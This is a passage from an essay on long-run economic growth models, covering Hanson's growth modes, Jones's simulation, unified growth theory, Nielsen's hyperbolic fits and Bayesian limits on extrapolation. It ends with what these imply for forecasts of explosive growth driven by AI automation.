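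In a draft from May 2000, Hanson joined the modes in two ways. The first adds four exponentials together. The second, which he prefers, combines three with the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

x is output in the old mode, y is output in the new mode, and a sets how suddenly the new mode replaces the old. If a is 1, the formula adds x and y. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near zero stretches it over centuries. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

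| Mode | Doubling time, four modes added | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years, dominant from 4700 BCE | 909 years, dominant from 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years, dominant from 1730 | – |
| Industry | 15 years, dominant from 1903 | 6.3 years, dominant from 2020 |

By Hanson's measure, the average error is 1.8% for the first version and 1.7% for the second. The best-fitting hyperbola, the path a power law traces over time, has an average error of 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. But each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has at most three. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman listed Hanson's paper among those that never systematically address how to measure how well a model fits.

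Hanson's account fits the farming era. In Roodman's series, output grew about 0.075% a year on average from 4000 BCE to 1000 CE, almost exactly the rate implied by Hanson's 909-year doubling time. Under a power law with B at 0.55, the growth rate would have risen nearly eightfold over those 5,000 years, but the series shows no such rise. However, Hanson and Roodman rely on much the same population estimates, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

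Some of the same estimates also suggest that growth jumped when farming began. AI Impacts found that world output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, while every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. But the population figures for those dates are part of the suspiciously regular series described earlier.

The evidence for the hunting mode is weaker. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* calculates the mode's doubling time from two endpoints, 10,000 protohumans two million years ago and 4 million modern humans at the dawn of farming, and assumes fairly steady growth between them. Hanson's series has one figure in the middle, half a million people in 750,000 BCE, which is close to what steady growth would give. But that figure comes from the Weiss paper in which Roodman found an apparent mistake. If the true number was 9.65 million, population fell between then and the dawn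 of farming.

Hanson's simplest explanation for a new mode is that it can't start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He doesn't derive these thresholds, so he takes the speed and date of every mode from the data. He also hints that industry came from science, which may have been the fast-growing sector inside the old economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took roughly a century to double.

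### Forecasting the next mode

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. In his preferred version of the model, doubling times shortened by factors of between about 150 and 240 at each change. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the paper's final version, Hanson says the next doubling time will be days. In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he says it will be a month or less, and that the change will arrive within a century or so and take under five years.

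Hanson extrapolates from very few cases. One of his three factors compares hunting with the growth of animal brains before humans, which he includes as a reference mode although brain size isn't economic output. The other two factors come from economic transitions, and they are similar only if industry is treated as a single mode. In the version with four added modes, which fits almost as well, the last two factors are about 15 and 4, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years.

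The timing of the next change is no more certain. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the preferred version puts the change in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson wrote. The other version puts it in 1963, 2032 or 2066.

In Hanson's preferred version, total growth is a weighted average of the rates in the two modes, and industry's weight reaches one half only in 2020. The model therefore also predicts that ordinary growth should still be rising, which we can now check. The table gives the growth rates that his published constants imply. Hanson used the DeLong (1998) series that adjusts output since 1800 for new kinds of goods, so a fair comparison requires adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to Roodman's figures.

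| Period | Growth in Roodman's series (% a year) | With 0.7 points added | Hanson's preferred version (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1950–2000 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

The model fits well up to 2000, where Hanson's data end, except in the period of the two world wars. After 2000 it overestimates growth by about a percentage point, and for 2026 it gives nearly 6%. The version Hanson liked less has done better, because its industry mode had already reached its full growth rate. It gives about 4.6% since 2000, close to the adjusted figure.

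Industry also reached different countries at different times. Even if every country had switched abruptly from one steady growth rate to another, world growth would have risen gradually. The very slow transition that Hanson estimates may therefore be partly a result of adding countries together.

### Jones's simulation from 25,000 BCE

Hanson's modes describe a pattern without modeling people's decisions. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 2001) simulates people who choose how much to work and how many children to have. The simulation starts in 25,000 BCE with 3.34 million people and moves forward 25 years at a time.

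Jones keeps Kremer's basic loop between people and ideas but adds two links between income and population. Death rates fall as people consume more. Birth rates first rise with wages, because poor families can then afford more children, and later fall, because an hour spent raising a child costs more in lost earnings when wages are high. Population growth and technological progress therefore both speed up and then slow down.

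The simulated economy doesn't always escape poverty. Each new person brings ideas but also leaves everyone with less land, and incomes can keep rising only if the first effect outweighs the second. In the notation used earlier for Kremer's loop, this requires

ψ / (1 − φ) > 1 − α

where ψ measures how research output responds to the number of researchers, φ how it responds to existing technology, and 1 − α is land's share of output. The illustrative values in the 1999 working paper satisfy the condition easily. They are 3/4 for ψ, 1/2 for φ and 1/3 for land's share, which makes the left side 1.5. While people live at subsistence, the same values correspond to a B of about 0.58, close to Roodman's 0.55.

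With settings like these, thousands of years of near-stagnation eventually give way to rapid growth without any outside push. Jones warns, however, that the date when growth takes off is quite sensitive to the settings. To match the population record exactly, he adds two influences from outside the model: temporary drops in productivity, as in wars and famines, and a change in the share of output that goes to inventors through patents, prizes or patronage. In his model, that share is also the share of workers who do research.

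In Jones's model, the number of new ideas per year rises by a factor of 110,000 between 25,000 BCE and the twentieth century. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, the help that old ideas give to finding new ones for a factor of 4, and higher rewards to inventors for the remaining 245, which is nearly half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Because research output in the model rises with the 3/4 power of the number of researchers, a factor of 245 implies that the inventors' share grew about 1,500-fold.

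In Jones's counterfactual, rewards for inventors don't improve greatly in the twentieth century, and the Industrial Revolution comes more than 300 years later. Most of the power-law calibrations that start in 1700 and match both growth rates also run late, but in Jones's simulation the rise in the inventors' share removes this delay.

No record of that share goes back to 25,000 BCE. If Jones chooses its values to match population, they will also reflect anything else that sped up invention, such as printing, schooling or the scientific method. The simulation shows how large the outside push would have to be in his model, but it isn't evidence that property rights provided that push.

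The fall in birth rates is also partly an input to the model. Jones used six pairs of income and population growth to estimate how people trade off consumption and children. Three describe the world in 1875–1900, 1960–1970 and 1980–1990, when population grew 0.8%, 2.0% and 1.8% a year. The other three are rough guesses, including zero population growth at incomes of $250 and $50,000. A simulation with these settings is bound to show population growth rising and then falling, although it could still have failed to combine that with a plausible path for income.

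### Theories in which stagnation ends by itself

Some economists have tried to build theories without the outside push. Jones says that in the 1998 versions of two of these theories, something like an industrial revolution was inevitable from the beginning. He contrasts them with a model by Robert Lucas that depends on an outside rise in the return to education.

In *Malthus to Solow* (2002), Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott model an economy with two ways of producing the same good. One uses land, labor and capital, like a farm, and the other uses only labor and capital, like a factory. The economists set in advance how fast each method improves. At first the factory method is so unproductive that nobody uses it. Farming improves slowly, population grows to match, and income per person stays flat. Once the factory method improves enough to be profitable at existing wages, production shifts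 to it. Because this method needs no land, population growth no longer lowers income per person.

The date of this takeoff depends on how far behind the factory method starts. If its productivity rises 0.5% a year relative to the level it needs to be profitable, it becomes profitable after 139 years if it starts at half that level, and after 278 years if it starts at a quarter. Economists can't observe the productivity of an unused technology, so they can choose a starting gap that puts the takeoff in the right century. Hansen and Prescott also assume that population growth first rises and then falls as living standards improve, so their theory doesn't explain why richer people have fewer children.

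Oded Galor and David Weil, in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), do explain it. In their model, parents decide how many children to have and how much to educate them, and education is more valuable when technology is changing quickly. In a small population technology changes slowly, so parents don't educate their children and use any extra income to have more of them. As the population grows, progress speeds up until schooling becomes worthwhile. Educated children then speed up progress further.

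Two effects now pull birth rates in opposite directions. Higher income lets families above subsistence afford more children, but faster technological change makes having fewer, better-educated children more attractive. The income effect is stronger early in the takeoff, so population and income rise together, but later the education effect becomes stronger and birth rates fall. Galor has since developed this account into unified growth theory, which treats stagnation, takeoff and modern growth as stages of a single process.

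The original paper is about the order of the stages and doesn't try to date them. In *The Galor–Weil Model Revisited* (2006), Nils-Petter Lagerlöf gave the model specific equations and numbers, and his simulated economy went through all three stages in order. One set of equations can therefore produce the whole sequence, but the timing of the takeoff still depends on the numbers he chose, including the starting conditions.

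Galor and Weil's model also omits the fall in death rates that precedes the fall in birth rates in the classic demographic transition. Jones points out that in the earlier theories of this kind, including theirs, population growth changes only through birth rates, and technological progress has no effect on mortality.

### When extra output stopped raising population

Davidson's explanation of the slowdown is much simpler. He argues that the feedback between output and population drove the acceleration until roughly 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. A semi-endogenous growth model can then cover both periods, because only the behavior of population has to change between them.

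The idea equation from Kremer's loop shows how this works. When population grows at rate n and technology at rate g, technology's growth rate itself changes each year by the fraction

ψ × n − (1 − φ) × g

More researchers raise technology's growth rate, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it. Suppose ψ is 1, φ is 1/2 and technology is growing 1% a year. In a Malthusian economy with α at 2/3, population grows three times as fast as technology, or 3% a year. Technology's growth rate then rises at a rate of 2.5% a year, which would take it from 1% to about 1.025% after one year, and population growth speeds up with it.

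If population instead grows 1% a year regardless of output, technology's growth rate rises by only 0.5% in relative terms in the first year and levels off at 2%. If population stops growing, progress gradually slows. The research process is the same in all three cases. In this model, a constant growth rate requires ever more researchers, so the model doesn't predict a fourfold rise in growth even though world population has more than quadrupled since 1880.

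Simple arithmetic supports part of the argument. GWP growth fell from 5.0% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% in 2010–2019, while population growth fell from about 2% to a little over 1%. Slower population growth therefore accounts for more than half of the slowdown in GWP growth, whatever role ideas play.

The explanation works less well for the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries. In the simple model, income per person grows steadily because population does. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, broke US growth since about 1950 into its sources and found that population growth contributed only a small part.

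| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Jones puts the contribution of population at around 20%, although 0.3 out of 2.0 is 15%. Education is the best-documented of the other sources. Americans averaged about 4 years of schooling in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raises output per worker by 5% to 7%. The figure for better use of talent mostly reflects declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, and Jones calls it very uncertain.

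The split between the last two sources depends on an assumption. Jones attributes the 1 percentage point left after subtracting everything else to new ideas. He assumes that the stock of ideas rises with the cube root of the number of researchers, so a labor force growing 1% a year contributes a third of a point. He assigns the rest to the growing share of workers in research. With a square root, population would contribute half a point, or a quarter of all growth.

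Roodman objects that US population growth slowed without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. Jones can use the accounting to answer that education and research effort were rising in the meantime, and that US population growth is the wrong measure because Americans also use ideas from the rest of the world. But on this account the steady 2% growth is partly a coincidence, because several temporary increases happened to add up to roughly the same total decade after decade. The model reproduces this steady growth only when economists supply those increases as data. Schooling and the share of people in work can't rise forever, so Jones expects that growth could slow markedly.

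Using one model for both periods raises another difficulty. Bloom and his colleagues found that US research effort has grown enormously since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed level or declined. Jones converts their result into a φ of about −2, with ψ set to 1. With those values and land's share at 1/3, the formula for B gives 1 − (1/3 × 3), or zero. The Malthusian economy would then grow exponentially without accelerating. It would also be exactly on the boundary of the condition in Jones's earlier paper, so incomes would never take off.

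The comparison is rough because the two papers define technology somewhat differently. Including capital and education helps, but the modern research data still gave a B of only about 0.15 by Roodman's conversion. Something besides birth rates has to differ between the two periods. Ideas may have been easier to build on in the past than now, or improving institutions may have driven part of the acceleration, as in Jones's simulation.

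Returns to research also determine how quickly growth should settle after the link between output and population breaks. Jones considers an economy whose technology is growing 2% a year when its long-run rate is 1%. Closing half the gap takes 14 years with the estimate for the whole US economy and 203 years with the estimate for computer chips, where the difficulty of finding ideas has risen much more slowly. A model this flexible is consistent with both the steady growth of the past century and a sharp slowdown in the next.

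Davidson concludes that semi-endogenous models are a better default for projecting growth than Roodman's, unless some technology, such as advanced AI, makes the effective workforce depend on output again. The case is strong for total output, because the fall in birth rates is well documented, happened at about the right time, and breaks the link that makes growth accelerate under a power law. But the fall doesn't explain why nineteenth-century growth was faster than Roodman's equation predicted.

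### Is there a takeoff to explain?

Ron Nielsen rejects the premise of all these theories. He argues that a single hyperbola fits world output for almost a thousand years, and that there was therefore no stagnation, no takeoff and no effect of the Industrial Revolution on the path of growth. The post *Hyperbolic growth* takes a milder view, suggesting that someone who noticed the economy doubling every 4,000 years could have predicted industrialization fairly well as "a few doublings from now". In Roodman's series, output grew at about that pace around 5000 BCE and then doubled eight or nine times by 1820.

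Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, plots 1 divided by GWP, because a power law with B at 1 turns into a falling straight line on such a plot. Using Maddison's data for 1000 to 1955, he gets

GWP = 1 / (0.01684 − 0.000008539 × year)

in billions of 1990 dollars, which becomes infinite in 1972. By his own account, the economy left this curve for a slower path around 1955. The table compares growth on the curve with growth in Roodman's series, which draws on much of the same data.

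| Period | Nielsen's curve (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1600–1700 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1960 | about 6 | 4.7 |

The curve fits respectably for one with only two constants, especially between 1700 and 1870. This supports part of Nielsen's argument, that steadily accelerating growth can look like stagnation followed by a takeoff even without a break. But the curve misses the steepest part of the rise. Actual growth in 1870–1913 was about 16 times the seventeenth-century rate, compared with only four times on the curve.

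Nielsen plots 1 divided by GWP, which makes this miss hard to see. For 1913, the curve gives a GWP of about $2.0 trillion, but the actual figure was about 40% higher, at $2.8 trillion. On the plot, that gap is less than 2% of the line's height in the year 1000. The plot magnifies errors when GWP is small and shrinks them when it is large, so a surge during industrialization barely bends the line.

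His regional results also fit badly with a single law. He reports that Western Europe followed a curve that would have reached infinity in 1929, but slowed around 1900, and that Eastern Europe slowed around 1890. Africa switched to a curve 4.2 times as steep around 1820, which he links to colonization, and Asia sped up around 1950. The straight line for the world up to 1955 therefore combines data from several regions that had already left their own curves with data from the rest.

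Nielsen (2015) also uses more than one curve, dividing the past 12,000 years of world population growth into three hyperbolic episodes (10,000 to 500 BCE, 500 to 1200 CE and 1400 to 1950 CE) with transitions between them. Three curves with freely chosen start and end dates have more adjustable constants than Hanson's modes. The early dates also depend on population estimates that What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes as "educated guess-work".

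Galor's theory is largely about income per person, so total output is a poor measure for finding the takeoff it describes. Total output can stay on the same curve if growth that once supported more people starts making each person richer instead. Income per person did take off. In Roodman's series, it grew by only a few hundredths of a percent a year before 1700. World figures that Jones takes from Lucas show it growing 0.17% a year from 1750 to 1850, 0.88% from 1850 to 1950 and 2.20% from 1950 to 1990.

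## What does a good fit to the past show about the future?

A good fit to the past mainly shows that a curve summarizes the historical record well. To use the curve as a forecast, we also need to know why the economy grew as it did and whether the same causes are still at work, and we can't learn that from most of the historical record.

### Four claims behind a forecast

Anyone who extrapolates a growth curve relies on four claims:

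- The curve describes the data.
- The proposed mechanism produced the growth.
- The mechanism still operates.
- The curve holds for economies larger than any so far.

A curve can fit past data well and still fail as a forecast. Von Foerster's curve closely fitted population estimates spanning 2,000 years, and feedback between population and technology was a plausible explanation for its shape. But the curve failed when birth rates fell in richer countries, and it would have failed anyway before the date when it predicted an infinite population.

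To test whether a curve describes the data, analysts have to specify what kind of errors they would accept. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, Roodman pointed out that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits any data if the error term is left unspecified, because that term can account for every gap between the two. If a curve has the right shape, its errors should be independent. The power law's errors for gross world product (GWP) are not, since the curve is too high or too low for several periods in a row.

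Different mechanisms can produce the same growth curve, so evidence for any one of them has to come from testing its parts separately. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is one such test. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argues from some brief reading on the history of agriculture that Kremer's model probably overstates the role of innovation in early growth. Farmers also raised output by clearing land, keeping more draft animals and adopting crops that others had domesticated. If these changes caused much of the growth, output could have followed Kremer's curve even though his equation for the growth of ideas was wrong.

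Only recent data can show whether higher output still leads to more people, the mechanism behind the past acceleration. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* plots how long the world economy took to double at each date and finds a nearly straight line pointing to a singularity in the early twenty-first century. The essay dates the break in this pattern to 1960. Better population figures for 1000 BCE would make the line more or less convincing as history, but they couldn't show whether the mechanism still operates.

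Historical data cannot directly test how the economy behaves at sizes it has never reached. Evidence about this has to come from other sources, such as physical limits on energy use or the time it takes to build and adopt new technology.

### The same past with different futures

Two models can fit the same historical data and give completely different forecasts. For example, an economy that follows a power law with B at 0.5 and grows 3% a year today would have been a quarter of its present size 67 years ago and a sixteenth of it 200 years ago. A second economy could have been the same size as the first on each of those dates, but with a growth rate that stayed constant within each period and jumped at the start of the next.

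| Years from today | Size, power law (today = 1) | Size, separate periods (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| −467 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| −200 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| −67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 100 | 3.5 |

Between the past dates in the table, the second economy is never more than about 13% larger than the first. HYDE's error range for world population in 1700 is plus or minus 25%, so estimates for dates before the nineteenth century are too imprecise to distinguish the two economies. Modern statistics are precise enough, but they cover only the end of the record.

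The projection for the second economy assumes that its latest growth rate, about 2.1% a year, will last. But each of that economy's past periods was half as long as the one before, with growth about twice as fast. If that pattern continues, the next periods will last 33, 17 and 8 years, and infinitely many of them will fit into the next 67 years. The second economy then reaches infinity on the same date as the first. Roodman similarly points out that Hanson's growth modes lead to a singularity if each mode gives way to a faster one. A model with separate periods therefore needs a rule for when the next period starts and how fast the economy will grow in it before it can be used for long-range forecasts.

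Technology forecasters have had the same kind of dispute. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the long argument between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts a technological singularity in the 2040s, and Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth where Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the leveling off will take.

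S-curves are no safer to extrapolate. In 2005 Modis fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%. According to Fisher and Severini, about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis had offered his figure as a rough idea, but the example shows that the early part of an S-curve can be a poor guide to its ceiling.

### How far a good fit should move a forecast

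Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change our confidence in a model. As a hypothetical example, suppose we start with 50% confidence in an accelerating model and 50% in a model with separate periods. If the observed record is four times as probable under the accelerating model as under the other, the odds go from even to four to one in its favor. Our confidence is then 80% in the accelerating model and 20% in the other.

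That 80% is our confidence that the model explains the past. Suppose the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is 90% if the model is right and its feedback still works, and 5% if the feedback has stopped or the rival is right. The table shows the forecast before and after we take the historical record into account.

| Chance that the feedback still works | Forecast with the models at 50% and 50% | Forecast with the models at 80% and 20% |
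|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48% | 73% |
| 50% | 26% | 39% |
| 10% | 9% | 12% |

If it is certain that the feedback still works, the good fit adds about 25 percentage points to the forecast. If there is only a 10% chance that it works, the same fit adds less than 3 points. Someone can therefore accept the accelerating model as the best account of the past and still consider explosive growth unlikely. The fall in birth rates is much stronger evidence about which row to use than the data for earlier centuries.

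### Why the record supports only a modest update

The factor of four in the example is right only if we haven't counted the same evidence twice. Suppose it came from two findings that each favored the accelerating model by two to one. If the second finding repeats the first, the real factor is two, and our confidence in the model should rise only to 67%. Researchers make the same mistake when they treat interpolated figures as separate observations, or treat two series as independent when both draw on the same population atlas.

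There is also only one world history, and economists can't rerun the past 12,000 years to see how often industry appears. Separate continents could stand in for repeated trials, but Roodman's main source has population estimates for the Americas at only seven dates between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

The amount of evidence also depends on how we measure time. In Roodman's series, GWP doubled about 15.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019. The 49 years from 1970 to 2019 are 0.4% of that span but contain 2.4 of the doublings, or about a sixth. If growth depends on the size of the economy, doublings are the more natural unit, and the slowdown since 1970 is a substantial part of the record. Measuring time in doublings gives the slow early millennia less weight, but it also gives the recent slowdown more.

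Choosing a model's parameters after seeing the takeoff weakens the test further. Bayes' rule averages the probability of the record over all the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand, so using only the best-fitting values makes the model look too good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model allows the takeoff to happen in any of 20 centuries, all equally likely at first. With the right century, the observed record is four times as probable as under a rival model, and with any other it is practically impossible. On average, the record is then only 0.2 times as probable as under the rival (four divided by 20). If the two models seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the first should fall from 50% to about 17%.

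Christiano objected that a model of history as three exponential periods has more constants than a power law, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and any one version of it is less probable before looking at the data. Another participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's review found this only mildly convincing, because evidence about how similar systems behave could easily outweigh the difference in complexity.

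Christiano also said that people consider the three-period model only because of a folk belief that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden. In his view, Garfinkel can't use that tradition to propose the model and then dismiss the rest of the traditional evidence as guesswork. But researchers also chose the power law after seeing the pattern it describes. Population growth had been speeding up for centuries when von Foerster and his colleagues published their equation in 1960. A correct forecast of later growth would support either model more than another fit to the same history.

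### The dispute over outside views

An outside view starts from how often something has happened in comparable cases and sets aside the details of the present one, while an inside view starts from those details. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasts improve when people add an outside view to an inside one.

Roodman presents his model as an outside view of economic growth. His inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Even in the United Nations' high projection from 2019, population growth falls from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. US income per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and countries that are growing faster will probably slow down as they catch up. But he points out that growth has sped up markedly at least twice in 10,000 years, and that hardly anyone saw either change coming. He thinks forecasters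 learn something from the conflict between the two views, and he doesn't want the long trend to replace the inside view. He also thinks that declaring the present completely different from the past adds an assumption we may not need.

It is hard to decide which cases are comparable. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman acknowledged that a power law and a series of exponentials are both arguably outside views, and that even the growth of bacteria could be used as an outside view. Bacteria in a dish grow exponentially and then run out of food, so that comparison gives a very different forecast.

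Garfinkel doubts that one equation can cover such different economies. Foragers who move from place to place can't accumulate much capital, and human evolution may have been the main source of growth for most of the foraging era. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, and organized research played almost no part in their growth. Modern countries also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to their size, and some have surged after removing an obstacle such as bad political institutions. Pre-industrial societies may have faced many such obstacles. Garfinkel adds that the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas after 1500 may have caused much of the next population surge, which anyone fitting a curve to those centuries would be treating as part of a general law.

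Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump harder to explain. If seven factors affect growth and change at different times, growth should rise gradually, so a jump requires them to change together. Garfinkel answered that, as far as historians can tell, the factors did change within the same few centuries, and that we can accept this without knowing why. He also thought these changes might be linked. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, expanding trade raised English wages, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines that ran on cheap coal.

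Christiano and Garfinkel disagree less about the future than about the past. Christiano's forecast from the long record is roughly "maybe, maybe not". He thinks further acceleration is the best single guess, but that decades of slower growth have made stagnation more likely. Garfinkel concludes that we have less reason to expect explosive growth than the power law suggests, and considers the two accounts of history about equally plausible. Christiano thinks a history of unpredictable revolutions still implies that another could come, and that Garfinkel's richer account would lower the odds of acceleration only if it explained why the revolutions are over.

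Christiano is right that not knowing what caused past accelerations doesn't make steady growth certain, but it doesn't justify the power law's dates either. Giving Roodman's model a 1% weight adds only about one percentage point to the probability of an explosion. Roodman argued that even a small weight should matter because the model's average future output is infinite, and any fraction of infinity is infinite. But that infinite average comes from the part of the curve that nobody believes, so it is a poor reason to move a forecast further.

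Evidence against the B of 1 that Garfinkel tested doesn't rule out a smaller positive value. When Garfinkel fitted population growth up to 1700 with B free to vary, he got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1, but it includes both 0, which means ordinary exponential growth, and values close to Roodman's estimate for GWP. But the size of B matters for any forecast about this century. At 3% growth, the singularity is 33 years away if B is 1, 67 years if B is 0.5 and 333 years if B is 0.1.

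Fisher and Severini make a broader objection, aimed mainly at predictions of transformative AI. They argue that anyone who extrapolates technological history must give good reasons to believe the historical process stays much the same over the long term. They also object that a single growth law for all of history leaves no room for events that could have turned out differently, such as wars or economic crises. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in the early 1900s extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected the pace of progress to become practically infinite by 2025.

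They are right that the burden of proof falls on the forecaster. But their claim that science can't settle what path technological growth will take is too strong for models with a stated mechanism. Economists can measure whether richer families have more children and how much research it takes to raise productivity. Davidson used this kind of evidence to argue that the old feedback stopped around 1880.

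### A model that is right for a while

A model doesn't have to hold forever to be useful. Ord compares accelerating growth with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well and then fails as the process nears a limit. In the standard equation for an S-curve,

yearly increase in A = k × A − k × A² / K

A is the size of whatever is growing, k is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is 1% of K, the second term reduces growth by only 1%, so the curve looks exponential. When A reaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Ord suggests that a similar term could eventually stop superexponential growth. The accelerating model would still be a success if it predicted a substantial stretch of growth better than equally simple alternatives and helped explain why growth was so fast.

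Ord developed this argument for AI capabilities, but it applies to any power law. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how far the curve holds. Suppose an economy is growing 3% a year, with B at 0.5. If the power law fails when the economy has quadrupled, growth peaks at 6% after 33 years. If it holds until the economy is 100 times its starting size, growth reaches 30% after 60 years. We can't tell from a good fit to the past which of these will happen.

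The power law's useful range may also have ended already. World output growth peaked at about 5% a year in the 1960s and has been lower since. Anyone who defends the power law as a good model up to some limit therefore has to explain why that limit lies ahead and not in the 1960s.

Ord also identifies a limit on speed. Any feedback loop takes time to complete, because people have to turn one round of improvements into the next. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds have to become arbitrarily short. If rounds have a minimum length and each one raises A by a fixed percentage, growth speeds up while the rounds shorten and then settles at a steady rate. In Kremer's loop, each round includes the time children need to grow up, which higher output can't shorten much. The loop therefore couldn't speed up forever, even if parents still had more children whenever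 output rose.

### What a failed hindcast leaves open

A failed hindcast counts against the model and the dates calculated from it, but it isn't evidence that growth will stay steady. A steady-growth model fails the same test. GWP grew 0.13% a year in the seventeenth century, and at that rate from 1700 it would have reached about $600 billion in 2019, less than 1% of the actual figure. A forecaster in 1700 could have correctly rejected every available growth curve and still been wrong to expect little change.

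Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that he would drop the projection from Roodman's model if better data clearly ruled out the accelerating pattern. But he expects that a good replacement would still show a substantial chance of explosive growth this century. The main alternative he knows of, Hanson's, also projects a dramatic speed-up. Hanson calculates that even a growth mode that doubled output only every two years, and lasted for more doublings than any mode so far, would be over in 40 years.

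Karnofsky admits that nothing guarantees a regular pattern in the modes, and calls Hanson's projection a best guess. He adds that the theoretical argument for explosive growth, in which new technology takes over the work of producing goods and ideas, doesn't depend on the historical fit, although losing the fit would make his overall case somewhat weaker. This is reasonable, but the theoretical argument then needs its own evidence that the technology will work as described, because a historical curve that failed can't support it.

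Growth could also accelerate because of a sector that has been too small to have much effect on historical totals. Christiano suspects that apparent jumps in the past happened this way, when a fast-growing group became large enough to affect the world total. Suppose that a sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every two years, while everything else grows 3% a year. Total growth is then about 3.4%, as in an ordinary good year. If both rates continue, the sector reaches a tenth of the economy in less than eight years, and total growth is nearly 7%. After about 15 years it reaches half, and total growth is 22%. A model fitted only to past totals would have given almost no warning. Forecasters would have had to study the sector itself and ask whether it could keep doubling to see the change coming.

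## What follows for forecasts of explosive growth from AI?

A failed hindcast weakens a forecast only to the extent that the forecast relies on the long historical series. Roodman's median date of 2047 relies entirely on that series. Most recent forecasts of explosive growth from AI start instead from modern data on research, automation or AI itself, so a failed hindcast does little to weaken them.

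### What remains of Davidson's case

Davidson wrote his 2021 report to find out whether economics rules out his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecasts about AI. She gave roughly a 50% chance by 2050, and 80% by 2100, to AI that makes GWP grow 20–30% a year. He offers three reasons to take such growth seriously:

- AI systems could take the place of the extra people in the old loop between output, population and ideas, and so restart the historical acceleration.
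- Many models built to explain modern steady growth predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers.
- Growth has risen greatly before, for reasons that nobody fully understands, so we shouldn't rule out another rise.

The argument from history combines a pattern of accelerating growth with a feedback loop that AI could restart. If the pattern fails a hindcast, the centuries before 1880 are no longer good evidence that the restarted loop would be strong enough to accelerate growth. The loop may still work, but forecasters would have to estimate its strength from modern data on how hard new ideas are to find.

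Failures to reproduce the distant past barely weaken the argument from modern models, because economists designed those models for a period of steady growth. The argument's weakness is that nobody has observed an economy in which machines can replace most workers, so a model's success in explaining the twentieth century doesn't test its predictions for such an economy.

The argument from ignorance needs only the fact that growth rose, and hindcasts don't cast doubt on that. The probability it supports depends on whether we count years or doublings of GWP. Suppose industrialization is the only jump in 12,000 years. If we count years, the chance of another jump before 2100 is under 1%. The chance is about 16% if we count doublings, because GWP has doubled only about 15.5 times in that span and would double another 2.6 times by 2100 at 2.5% growth. Neither figure comes from Davidson, and another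 jump wouldn't necessarily take growth to 30%.

Forecasts of steady growth also rely on history, mainly the past 150 years. In the most comprehensive expert survey Davidson found, the average forecast for growth in income per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every expert thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the organizers had shown the experts growth data only for 1900–2000 and hadn't mentioned advanced AI. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is highly plausible too.

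### How AI could restart the feedback

If AI can do the work of both workers and researchers, higher output can again lead to more researchers, and so more ideas. For example, a company that earned more could buy more chips, run more AI researchers on them, and profit from what they invent.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put this into a simple model:

Y = A × K^β

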